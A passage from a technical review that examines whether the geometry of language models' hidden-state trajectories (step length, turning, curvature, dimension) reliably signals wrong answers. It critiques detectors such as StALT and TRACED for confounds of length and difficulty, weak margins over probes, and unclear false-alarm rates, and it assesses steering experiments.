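Length could affect the variance slope more strongly. If dispersion rises and then levels off, the slope will be lower in longer episodes. For example, dispersion values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a slope of 1, but eight more turns at 4 reduce it to about 0.2. Failed episodes are longer and have lower variance slopes, so length could account for some of the difference that the researchers interpret as premature convergence.

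Comparing the cosine at the same turn in successful and failed episodes avoids both problems, and Liang and colleagues plot this comparison for the Math task. The later turns still need careful interpretation, because the quick successes have ended by turn 15 and the remaining successful episodes are unusually slow ones that may not resemble the rest. A simple alternative is to calculate both measures from the first five or six turns of every episode that lasts at least that long. An early warning would have to use these turns anyway, before anyone knows how long the conversation will be.

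## Whether the difference has the same direction everywhere

A monitor that flags an answer when its hidden states move too little works only where hidden states move less for wrong answers than for right ones. Where they move more for wrong answers, the monitor does worse than guessing, as Chain-of-Embedding and CoT-Kinetics did for some models. Correcting for length does not remove this risk, because the direction of the difference may also depend on the model, task, layer and stage of the answer.

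### Longer steps in right answers, but not in every model

In the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, hidden states changed more when the answer was right, both from token to token and from layer to layer, according to *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. The researchers turned this observation into a score that needs no labels, StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition). Write $a_{t,l}$ for the distance between the states of tokens $t-1$ and $t$ at layer $l$, and $b_{t,l}$ for the distance that token $t$'s state moves between layers $l-1$ and $l$. Then

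$$w_{t,l} = \frac{e^{b_{t,l}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{t,k}}}, \qquad s_t = \sum_l w_{t,l}\,a_{t,l}$$

StALT is the average of $s_t$ over all tokens after the first, so it measures the step length between tokens, with more weight on layers where the token's state changes more. The weighting is exponential, so a layer where the state changes by 50 gets about 148 times as much weight as one where it changes by 45. Using only the layer where each token's state changes most altered AUROC by at most 0.0003 in ten tests. StALT is therefore, in effect, the average step length between tokens at that layer, and it doesn't include the turning angle.

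The researchers tested StALT on seven models, along with the plain average step length over all layers. The benchmarks included MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model | StALT, MATH-500 | StALT, GSM8K | StALT, MMLU-Pro outside science | Plain step length, MATH-500 | Plain step length, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
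| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The first five are reasoning models and the last two are not. The effect is clear in the Qwen3 family, but gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model and shows much less of it. On the science and mathematics half of MMLU-Pro, StALT's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80 for the Qwen3 models and only 0.53 for gpt-oss-20b. On the other subjects, which depend more on knowledge, the signal was weaker in Qwen3 but did not disappear. (A count of generated tokens did about as well as StALT in most tests, although StALT kept some predictive value among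 Qwen3-4B answers of similar length.)

The researchers describe the pattern as weaker in the non-reasoning models, but for plain step length it reverses. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, a randomly chosen wrong answer had longer steps than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time. The reported precision figures imply that the model got only about half of GSM8K right, which is low for a model specialized in mathematics. Some answers may therefore have failed because of their format, which could explain part of the reversal. This explanation fits Llama less well, since it seems to have got about three-quarters right.

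The researchers also evaluate the cosine of the angle, measured from the origin, between the states of neighboring tokens. On GSM8K, this cosine had AUROCs of only 0.16 to 0.19 for the Qwen3 models, and the researchers conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. But reversing the scores gives AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84, about the same as StALT's. Correct answers therefore went with larger angles between neighboring states in the Qwen3 models, but with smaller angles in the two non-reasoning models (AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.65).

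Trajectories tend to turn more sharply when neighboring hidden states are less similar. By the formula $-(1-\rho)/2$ for the update cosine, lowering the correlation between neighbors from 0.8 to 0.6 changes the cosine from −0.1 to −0.2. If the Qwen3 models follow this formula, their hidden states would turn slightly more from token to token in right answers than in wrong ones. This is only a prediction, but it is the opposite of the usual claim about failure, and anyone with the hidden states could check it.

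### Higher accuracy with less movement

The link between movement and success also changes with the conditions under which a model answers. On 472 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, StALT and accuracy were both higher in the trained version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version, and both rose again with thinking mode on. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 especially hard GPQA questions, thinking mode also raised accuracy, but StALT fell back to the base model's level.

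In another experiment, the researchers put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. As they supplied more of it, accuracy rose and StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. But when they supplied the full solution, the overall average recovered almost to its starting value, because a larger share of the answers was right. Suppose right answers average 10, wrong ones average 8, and half of the answers are right, so the overall average is 9. If both averages drop by 0.5 and the share of right answers rises to 75%, the overall average is still 9.

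Training the model on solutions to the same problems similarly raised accuracy slightly and steadily lowered StALT. The researchers interpret StALT as reflecting how much the model has to work out for itself. If so, low StALT could mean either that the model is failing or that it already has most of the answer. They advise against treating StALT as evidence of reliability without checking it against outside criteria.

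### Late steps differ more than early ones

Sun and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems. The wrong solutions fell behind the right ones only near the end, by about 5% between the last two steps and 12% from the last step to the answer marker.

This result seems to conflict with the StALT study, where wrong answers from the same model on the same benchmark had longer steps between tokens. Both can be true, because long steps can largely cancel out. Twenty steps of length 10 in random directions end about 45 units from the start. Twenty steps of length 8 end about 61 units away if every pair of steps has an average cosine of 0.1. The second path has shorter steps but covers more ground. (The studies also used different layers: Sun and colleagues used the last one, while the plain step length averages all of them.)

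Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a classifier that takes the hidden state just before the answer marker and the last movement, compressed to 128 numbers. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers, which depends on how far the state moves in particular directions. A weighted sum cannot calculate the total length of the movement or the angle between two movements, so the AUROC does not come from distance or curvature.

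The last movement may not be necessary either. The 0.87 figure comes from the best layer with one random seed. Over three seeds, the best-layer average was 0.853 for these features and 0.859 for just the state before the answer marker. These averages do not support Sun and colleagues' claim that the strongest predictors are differences between steps rather than the states themselves.

The early steps contained some information about whether a solution was right. A classifier using the difference between the first two step states reached an average AUROC of 0.63, even though the average distance between those states was the same for right and wrong solutions. Because the model wrote only one solution to each question, the direction of that movement may partly reflect how hard the question is.

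How early a difference appears also seems to depend on the model. After the first quarter of the tokens, StALT had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The latter result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that early steps in that model were similar.

### Surplus text moves less without turning more

If unproductive reasoning bends sharply, the text a model writes after it has effectively solved a problem should bend sharply too, because it often consists of repeated checking. He and colleagues compared the surplus text their editing model removed with the reasoning it kept. They call the surplus harmful because of its effect on training. A LLaMA3.2-3B model averaged 45.7% on three mathematics tests when trained on shortened solutions from one source, versus 36.3% when trained on the full solutions.

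Besides displacement, they measured forward progress, which is the part of each movement that leads toward the solution's final state $h_T$:

$$G_t = \frac{(h_t - h_{t-1}) \cdot (h_T - h_{t-1})}{|h_T - h_{t-1}|}$$

Progress efficiency is $G_t$ divided by the length of the movement. The hidden states come from a separate model that read the finished solutions, with one state taken at the end of each sentence.

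| Measure | Kept reasoning | Removed text | Solutions where removed text was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 44.9 | 21.9 | 79% |
| Displacement per token | 2.83 | 1.65 | 79% |
| Forward progress | 20.5 | 10.8 | 79% |
| Progress efficiency | 0.19 | 0.09 | 79% |
| One minus the update cosine | 1.17 | 1.09 | 73% |

Measuring forward progress adds little to measuring displacement. A movement between random states would make an angle of about 60 degrees with the direction of the final state, as in an equilateral triangle, so half of its length would count as forward progress. In the table, average forward progress is 46% of average displacement for the kept reasoning and 49% for the removed text, close to the 50% expected from random states.

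The efficiencies are much lower than one half because they are averages of per-sentence ratios, and many sentences hardly moved the state. If every sentence had an efficiency of either zero, leaving the state in place, or one half, the figures would imply that about 38% of the kept sentences and 18% of the removed ones moved the state, by roughly 120 units in both groups. Under this assumption, a smaller share of sentences in surplus text move the state, but they move it about as far.

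Motionless sentences could also explain the small difference in bending, because the formula gives a value of 1 when there is no movement, and more such sentences would pull the average toward 1. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that surplus text moves less, but weak evidence that it is straighter. It does not show that surplus text bends more. He and colleagues associate the surplus mainly with reduced movement, not with curvature.

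### Reasoning without written steps

Some models do part of their reasoning in "latent" steps. In each one, the model feeds a hidden state back in as the next input and produces a new state instead of a word. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two ways of training GPT-2 Small to do this. COCONUT gradually replaces written steps with latent ones, while CODI trains the latent version alongside one that reasons in words. Every path had six states, so differences in output length could not affect the results.

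How the paths turned depended on the training method. Updates in CODI mostly opposed each other, while those in COCONUT went from opposed to nearly perpendicular and back. In versions trained with SIM-CoT, which ties each latent step to a written one, CODI's updates were closer to perpendicular and COCONUT's opposed each other throughout.

Duraipandian and colleagues say that the update cosine describes the geometry of a trajectory, not the quality of the reasoning, because good reasoning may involve revision or exploring several possibilities. They also caution that shrinking steps may mean that the model is settling on something, but not necessarily on the right answer.

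Their results on path length are inconsistent. According to the discussion, shorter and simpler paths lead to right answers in CODI, but according to the appendix, right answers had slightly longer paths in both methods, with and without SIM-CoT. The appendix is probably more reliable because it describes the measurements directly. Even so, about 85% of the 8,792 problems came from the GSM8K training set, on which the models had been trained, so they may have memorized some of the right answers.

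### Which conflicts are real

The studies that compare successful with unsuccessful or surplus reasoning found these differences:

| Study | Path runs across | Measure | Label | Direction found | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Tokens | Net displacement per token; extrinsic curvature | Final answer | Right: more displacement, lower curvature | Four models, 4 to 8 billion parameters |
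| *Tracing the Traces* | Generated text | Net movement; total movement; alignment with the final state | Final answer | Right: more net movement, better alignment, often less total movement | Reasoning models |
| *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics* | Tokens | Average step length | Final answer | Right: longer steps in Qwen3, shorter in two non-reasoning models on mathematics | Seven models |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning steps | Distance between steps | Final answer | Right: longer late movements, no early difference | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
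| Liang and colleagues | Conversation turns | Update cosine; variance slope | Result of the episode | Successful: less turning, more spread | Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| He and colleagues | Sentences | Displacement; one minus cosine | Kept or removed, all answers right | Kept: more displacement, slightly more turning | A separate model reading the text |
| Duraipandian and colleagues | Latent steps | Path length | Final answer | Right: slightly longer | GPT-2 Small, two methods |
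| Wang and colleagues | Layers | Step length; angle between states | Final answer | Right: longer steps, smaller angles | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |

One apparent conflict comes from comparing totals with averages. In *Tracing the Traces*, wrong answers often had more total movement, while in the Qwen3 models wrong answers had shorter steps on average. If a wrong answer has twice as many steps as a right one, and its steps are 20% shorter on average, its total movement is still 60% greater.

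More movement can also accompany less turning. Longer steps alone would raise the displacement and lower the extrinsic curvature that Jiang and colleagues measured, so their results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking could reflect the same difference in step length that StALT detects in related models.

Jiang and colleagues, however, justify one of their scaling factors by saying that wrong answers have "vastly larger covariances". In their method, this means a larger average squared step before they reduce the path to eight dimensions. Most steps in wrong answers could still be shorter if a few were very long. For example, 99 steps of length 0.8 and one of length 10 have an average length of 0.89 but an average squared length of 1.63, while both averages are 1 if every step has length 1. Reporting the average step length in the eight-dimensional space would show whether the two studies agree. If wrong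 answers had longer steps there too, their higher extrinsic curvature would have to come from sharper turns or more uneven steps.

The reversal between the Qwen3 models and the two non-reasoning models is harder to dismiss, because the same study applied the same formula to the same benchmarks. Reasoning training may be the cause, but these models also differ in architecture, data and size. A better test would compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. Until someone explains the reversal, neither longer nor shorter steps can be used as a general sign of failure.

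The evidence on turning alone is more limited. The extrinsic curvature that Jiang and colleagues measured also depends on step length, and the text that He and colleagues removed was unnecessary rather than wrong. Only Liang and colleagues report a consistent difference between success and failure in a measure that depends only on turning angle, and their paths run across conversation turns. The studies in the table do not contradict each other about whether paths turn more sharply for wrong answers, mainly because so few tested it.

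## Whether curvature works as a failure indicator

Curvature carries some information about whether an answer is right, but no published study has validated it as a failure indicator. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, curvature alone had a lower AUROC than the better of two ordinary probes in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Their full detector, TRACED, which also uses displacement, did about as well as the probes or slightly better.

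### What validation requires

Suppose a company wants to use the shape of the hidden-state path to decide which of a model's answers a person should check. Before testing, it would need to choose the formula, the layer, and whether a high or low score signals a wrong answer. Otherwise, with 32 layers, six formulas and two directions, it could try 384 scores. On a test set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the best of 384 useless scores would reach an AUROC of about 0.62 by luck, if the scores for different layers and formulas were independent.

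The test questions must be new, and some comparisons should be between right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the score can't do well just by tracking difficulty. The test should also control for length, and the score should beat ones that take less compute, such as the number of tokens, the model's own token probabilities or a probe. If the company plans to use the score on other tasks or models, it has to test the score there too. It also needs to know how many right answers the chosen threshold will flag, because someone has to spend time on each false alarm.

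This is how TRACED and the correctness classifier in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, two of the detectors with the highest published scores, compare with these requirements:

| Requirement | TRACED | Classifier in *Geometric Signatures* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and direction chosen in advance | Formulas yes, but labeled answers help choose the space | Layer and features yes, but labeled answers set the weights |
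| New questions | Yes | Yes |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | No | No |
| Control for length | No | Partly, by using only the first 64 tokens |
| Control for difficulty | Partly, by steps in a reference solution | No |
| Gain over simpler scores | Small compared with probes | Clear for the largest model, small for the smallest |
| New tasks | Partly, after an adjustment | No |
| New models without retraining | No | No |
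| Known false-alarm rate | No | No |

Other studies cover some of the gaps. The work on phase-structured trajectories compares attempts at the same question. Sun and colleagues tested their probe on new tasks without retraining it, and it did much worse. But these studies use different measures, so their results together don't validate any one measure.

### TRACED against trained probes

Jiang and colleagues compared TRACED with two probes trained on the same labeled answers. One is a linear probe of the last token's hidden state. The other, SAPLMA, is a small neural network that can learn more complicated boundaries between right and wrong. This table shows how far TRACED's AUROC was above that of the better probe in each case:

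| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Fables | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.002 |
| GPQA | 0.071 | −0.055 | −0.023 | 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.015 |
| MATH | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Social IQA | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| TheoremQA | 0.021 | −0.027 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

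TRACED scores highest in 21 of the 24 cases, but its lead is below 0.01 in ten of those. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, it scored 0.749 on MATH against 0.747 for the linear probe, and 0.806 on GSM8K against 0.800 for SAPLMA. The GPQA results vary most, as we would expect if some of those test sets were as small as the scores suggest.

TRACED has its clearest advantage on Social IQA, where it leads by about 0.04 to 0.06 for every model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in open-ended reasoning, the last state doesn't contain enough of what happened earlier. This may partly explain the advantage, but they also classify Understanding Fables as open-ended, and there TRACED barely leads for two of the four models.

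TRACED's advantage for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is reported to be statistically significant on all six benchmarks, which is hard to accept for the smallest differences. On the fables, the linear probe scored 0.718 ± 0.021 and TRACED 0.719 ± 0.018, with a reported p-value of 0.034. Because both methods scored the same answers, the difference can be estimated more precisely than either score. But its margin of error can't be smaller than the gap between the two scores' margins, here about 0.003, so a difference of 0.001 can't be significant if the intervals are right.

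The intervals are probably too narrow. Even 2,000 independent answers would give a margin of about ±0.02 on GSM8K, wider than the reported ±0.014.

The comparison also doesn't show whether TRACED's lead comes from the shape of the path. TRACED uses every token's hidden state, while the linear probe uses only the last one. A probe trained on the average hidden state over the whole solution would also use the earlier tokens, but without measuring movement. If it did as well as TRACED, the lead would come from using more of the text.

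Curvature alone scored 0.06 below the better probe on average. Picking the better of two probes after seeing the results gives the probes a slight advantage, but the linear probe alone still beat curvature in 22 of the 24 cases. Curvature did well against the three scores based on token probabilities, which were weaker than the probes, and beat all three in 17 cases. Neither comparison shows whether adding curvature to a probe catches more errors, which is what a company that already had a probe would want to know.

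### What a threshold would catch

To see what these scores mean in practice, take TRACED's result for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, its false-positive rate was 0.65. Jiang and colleagues treat right answers as the positive class, so a "false positive" here is a wrong answer that the detector accepts. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the result would be:

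| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

A person who checked the 80 flagged answers would find 35 errors, compared with about eight in 80 answers picked at random. That could be worthwhile if checking takes little effort. But the detector would miss 65 errors, so about 7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, down from 10% without it. At the same setting, SAPLMA would catch 32 errors and the linear probe 29, so TRACED would catch three to six more errors per thousand answers.

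The value of a flag also depends on how often the model fails. If only ten of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would flag about 50 right answers and three or four wrong ones, so around 93% of the flags would be false alarms.

These figures assume that 95% of new correct answers would pass, which the published result doesn't guarantee. This kind of false-positive rate uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers in the test set itself, but a real user has to set the threshold on earlier answers. If five of 100 earlier correct answers fall below it, the share of new correct answers below it could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, even if nothing about the task changes.

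Jiang and colleagues present TRACED's lack of a manual threshold as an advantage, but its default rule assumes that half of the answers are right. The rule would flag too many answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and the reported results don't include the rule's false-alarm rate.

Setting up the detector also requires labeled errors. Its average AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B was 0.745 with 80 labeled samples and 0.803 with 400, and it barely improved with more. Half of the samples were correct answers and half were wrong. Collecting 200 wrong answers from a model that fails 10% of the time would require labeling about 2,000 answers.

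### Moving to a new task

A detector that needs thousands of new labels for each task would be expensive, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether TRACED could carry over from one benchmark to another. They found that direct transfer worked less well than training on the target task, and they attribute the loss to tasks having different typical values of displacement and curvature. Their remedy is to shift the bell curves learned on the old task by the difference between the two tasks' averages:

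$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}$$

The adjustment needs no labels from the new task, but it uses the average of a batch of answers from that task, so this isn't a test of the detector on an unseen task.

Another difficulty is that the average depends on how many answers are right. Suppose displacement per token on the old task averages 0.5 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and equal numbers of each. The boundary is then 0.4. On the new task, every value is 0.2 lower, so right answers average 0.3 and wrong ones 0.1. Without the adjustment, the detector would flag 84% of the right answers.

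If half of the new answers are right, the average over all of them is 0.2, and the adjustment moves the boundary from 0.4 to 0.2, which is the correct position. The detector then flags only 16% of right answers. But if 90% of the new answers are right, the average is 0.28, and the boundary moves only to 0.28. The detector then flags 42% of right answers, mainly because the model is better at this task. A user could correct for this by estimating the model's accuracy on the new task, but that would require some labels.

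The published test can't show how serious this problem is because it measures transfer with the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the detector ranks the answers. If the bell curves for right and wrong answers have the same spread, shifting both curves adds the same amount to every answer's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The improvement that Jiang and colleagues found must therefore come from differences in spread, and it is weak evidence that a threshold would transfer.

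They also fitted one version of the detector to the combined data from all the benchmarks. It did somewhat worse than separate versions but remained competitive on most tasks, which supports the idea that right and wrong answers differ in similar ways across these tasks. But they tested this version on tasks included in the combined data, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform on a new task.

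### Predicting success after 64 tokens

The early results in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* seem more impressive. The study used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 86 MATH-500 questions three times. Half of the questions had the lowest difficulty rating, 1, and half had the highest, 5.

The researchers measured two different things. For difficulty, they used the effective dimension of the path across tokens, which is the number of directions needed to capture most of the variation in the hidden states. Let $\nu_1 \geq \nu_2 \geq \dots$ be the amounts of variance along the path's principal directions. The effective dimension at threshold $\rho$ is the smallest $k$ for which

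$$\frac{\nu_1 + \dots + \nu_k}{\nu_1 + \nu_2 + \dots} \geq \rho$$

If the variances were 6, 3 and 1, two directions would capture 90% of the total. With a threshold of 95%, the 7B model's paths had an average effective dimension of 155 on easy questions and 285 on hard ones. Effective dimension separated easy from hard questions with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 for the three models.

Answer length probably accounts for some of this gap, because a path with 60 states can vary in at most 59 directions. The gap hardly changed when the researchers excluded answers that reached the 1,200-token limit, but the remaining answers to hard questions could still be longer. The result was just as strong for the first fifth of each answer, but that doesn't rule out an effect of length either, since a fifth of a long answer is longer than a fifth of a short one. However, the participation ratio, a second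 measure of dimension, also differed between easy and hard questions, and it should depend less on length because it gives less weight to minor directions.

The researchers used a separate classifier to predict correctness. It reduces each hidden state to 15 numbers and then calculates seven features: the average position, the spread around it, the first state, the last state, the average velocity, the average step length and the variation in step length. Of the resulting 77 numbers per answer, 75 describe positions, spreads or movement along particular directions. None of the 77 is a turning angle or a curvature, so the classifier's success is not evidence that curvature predicts correctness.

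The researchers describe the layer and the classifier as preregistered, meaning chosen before the analysis, but the paper doesn't link to a registration. They also tested two other layers in the difficulty analysis and got almost the same results, so a lucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain the results of that analysis.

For correctness, the most useful test gave the classifier exactly 64 tokens of every answer, so that the length of the observed text couldn't help it. The last row of this table is a calculation from the models' accuracy on easy and hard questions. It gives the AUROC of a "detector" that sees only the difficulty rating:

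| AUROC for predicting a correct answer | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, first 64 tokens | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, whole answer | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Difficulty rating alone | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The 7B model, for instance, answered 96% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones correctly. Easy questions therefore account for 67% of its right answers but only 7% of its wrong ones. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.80, which is one half plus half the difference between these two shares.

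For the 1.5B model, the difficulty rating alone did better than the classifier after 64 tokens and about as well as the classifier after the whole answer. For the other two models, the classifier did better by 0.04 to 0.10. That advantage might come from the reasoning or from finer differences in difficulty that the rating misses. Some level-5 questions are presumably much harder than others for these models, and the hidden state at the first token already reflects the question.

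The 0.5B model's result is also suspicious because the classifier gained nothing from the rest of the answer. If it were detecting mistakes, it should do better once the model has had time to make them, and most errors in Ana's problem, for example, would come after the first few tokens. We would expect it to do nearly as well at the start if it were detecting hard questions instead.

Comparing the curvature of right and wrong answers to the same question would test whether it indicates failure, but this dataset is too small for that. It has three answers per question, so even a question with both right and wrong answers gives only two pairs to compare. Perhaps 30 or more answers per question would be enough to tell, using questions that the model gets right about half the time.

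Some answers counted as failures may also have been unfinished. For the 7B model, 21 of the 129 answers to hard questions reached the token limit. If all 21 counted as wrong, they would make up more than a quarter of its 72 wrong answers. Predicting that an answer will run too long is useful, but it differs from detecting faulty reasoning.

In a matched test on the 7B model's complete answers, the classifier outperformed the other methods, with an AUROC of 0.91. LLM-Check, an earlier group of scores based on hidden states, attention and token probabilities, reached 0.84 at best. But after a fifth of the answer, LLM-Check's hidden-state score almost matched the classifier (0.89 against 0.90). For the 0.5B model, an entropy-based score was slightly ahead at one of the five comparison points. The geometry therefore improves on other methods in some conditions, but its advantage is smallest early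 in the answer, when a warning would save the most computing time.

### Different kinds of error

Even a well-tested score might work for only some errors. Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, trained probes to estimate how strongly a hidden state reflects each of seven roles, such as retrieving knowledge, calculating, committing to an answer and checking it. They then examined how these estimates changed over the course of wrong answers, and distinguished five routes to failure. In Ana's problem, the routes might look like this:

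| Route | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Early commitment | It settles on 32 dollars at once and then finds steps that seem to fit |
| Fragmented support | It keeps returning to the prices without combining them |
| Rule failure | It gives the amount spent, although the question asks for the change |
| Verification without correction | It checks the subtraction but keeps the wrong answer |
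| Long unsupported continuation | It loses track of the prices and carries on writing |

Ding and colleagues didn't measure curvature, but these routes could plausibly produce differently shaped paths. If a model keeps returning to the prices, its path might well turn sharply and make little progress. A model that commits early to 32 dollars might instead write a short, confident solution with a path as straight as a correct answer's.

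An overall detection rate can hide this difference. Suppose that 60 of 100 errors involve wandering and the other 40 are confident. A detector that catches 55% of the wandering errors, but flags confident errors only as often as right answers, at 5%, will catch 33 of the first kind and two of the second. That makes 35 in total, the same as TRACED in the GSM8K example. The total doesn't show that the detector misses 38 of the 40 confident errors, which are arguably the ones people most need to be warned about.

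It is unclear how distinct the five routes are. A simple set of rules for sorting the failed answers assigned 99% of the early commitments and 84% of the failed verifications to the right route, but only 25% of the rule failures and 9% of the cases of fragmented support. The rules came from the definitions of the routes, so even the high figures don't independently confirm that the routes exist.

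Ding and colleagues trained the probes on rough labels based on the type of task, the position in the text and whether the answer was right, rather than on labels from human readers. A probe for "checking" may therefore partly detect right answers. This could help to explain their most consistent result, that wrong answers had less checking relative to commitment in all eight models they tested.

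That result seems to conflict with the idea of hesitation loops, since Jiang and colleagues found that wrong answers returned to reflection more often than right ones. Both findings may hold in their own settings, because the two studies define reflection and checking differently, and Ding and colleagues asked for only two to four short steps. If so, a detector that treats reflection as a warning sign could fail on short answers, where a lack of reflection may instead indicate an error.

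Ding and colleagues also combined five signs of trouble, including early commitment, frequent switching between roles and late checking, into a single score. In their main results, the score was higher for wrong answers than right ones at every model size. In a later robustness test, however, the difference was slightly negative with the same equal weights (−0.022) and ranged from −0.107 to 0.061 with random weights. They conclude that the score shouldn't be reduced to one threshold, because different signs dominate in different failures.

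The mix of failures also depends on the task. Most answers to formal mathematics questions were wrong, but the models declined to answer 68% of questions that required combining several facts. If these refusals count as failures, a detector could score well on such questions just by identifying refusals, which anyone can already do by reading the answer.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The tests of TRACED and of the classifier in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ding and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. Some tests of scores across layers used models with about 70 billion.

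All of these models have publicly available weights, which outside researchers need in order to read the hidden states. Companies offer many of the most capable models only through services that return text, so only their developers could test or use a hidden-state detector on them. The published scores for TRACED and the classifier in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* come from the teams that designed them. Tests by other teams would be valuable, particularly since Chain-of-Embedding and CoT-Kinetics did less well when competitors tested them.

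A threshold set on one model might not work on a model of a different size, even within the same family. The gap in effective dimension between hard and easy questions grew from 52 in the 0.5B model to 129 in the 7B model, and the typical values changed too. A threshold halfway between the 0.5B model's averages for easy and hard questions would be about 160. The 7B model averaged 155 on easy questions, so this threshold would probably classify many of them as hard.

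## Whether changing the trajectory changes the answer

A correlation between curvature and error doesn't establish whether curvature causes errors, errors cause curvature, or hard problems cause both. To investigate, some researchers alter a model's hidden states during generation, some use the shape of the trajectory to decide when the model should continue reasoning or stop, and some reward a particular shape during training.

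Altering hidden states is the most direct test of cause, but only if the change affects curvature and little else. Using the trajectory's shape to decide when to intervene tests whether the shape is a useful sign. Patients may recover when a doctor treats everyone whose temperature passes 39 degrees, but their recovery doesn't show that the fever caused the illness. Rewarding a shape can change how a model writes in many ways, so a better score doesn't show which change was responsible.

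### Moving hidden states toward a typical correct path

Sun and colleagues steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward an "ideal trajectory" while it solves GSM8K problems. They take correct solutions to the training questions, record the final-layer state just before each "Step" marker, and compress it to 128 numbers. The ideal trajectory consists of the average compressed state at each step. If $z_j$ is the model's compressed state before step $j$ of a new solution, and $\mu_j$ is the average for that step, the deviation is

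$$\delta_j = |z_j - \mu_j|$$

The method intervenes when either this deviation or the sum of the deviations so far exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold for each step on held-out data to catch wrong solutions while leaving right ones alone. The correction moves the state toward $\mu_j$ along the 32 directions in which the states vary most, and the method can apply it several times in one solution.

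On problems the model originally solved in six steps, steering raised accuracy from 75.44% to 83.04%, and on seven-step problems from 67.69% to 75.38%. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with up to five steps. The percentages fit 171 six-step problems, with 129 right answers before steering and 142 after, and 65 seven-step problems, with 44 right before and 49 after. At least 97% of the originally right answers stayed right, so steering spoiled at most three of the 129 and one of the 44. It must therefore have corrected 13 to 16 of the 42 wrong six-step answers and five or six of the 21 wrong seven-step answers. Steering corrected many more of these answers than it spoiled, but the net gain of 18 is only about 1.4% of the 1,319 questions in the test set.

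The correction moves the hidden state, which can make the path bend more. Suppose the ideal path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 0), a turn of 90 degrees, and the model's path passes through (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 1), a turn of 23 degrees. Moving the middle state halfway to the ideal, to (1, 0.6), sharpens the turn to 62 degrees. So even a large improvement from this kind of steering wouldn't show that straighter paths lead to better answers.

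It is also unclear how the correction works. In a transformer, the final-layer state directly affects only the next-token prediction, because later tokens draw on earlier layers. Sun and colleagues measure deviations at the final layer. If they also steer there, as their description suggests, a push can change only which token comes next. The model always picks its most probable token, so if that token is "Step" with or without the push, the rest of the solution stays the same. Every corrected answer would then come from a push that changed the next token, perhaps making the model write another step instead of its answer. Forcing the same token change without altering the hidden state would test this explanation, and a push of the same size in a random direction would show whether the ideal trajectory matters.

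The same researchers control the length of solutions more convincingly. They average the difference between the states before each step and the state before the answer marker, then add or subtract a multiple of this vector as the model writes. Pushing the states toward the end-of-reasoning region shortened solutions, and pushing them away lengthened them. The effect grew fairly steadily up to a strength of about 0.8, beyond which the model fell into repetitive loops. This is causal evidence that a direction in the hidden states affects when the model stops. But accuracy changed by only about one percentage point at strengths up to 0.4.

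### Pushing along the difficulty direction

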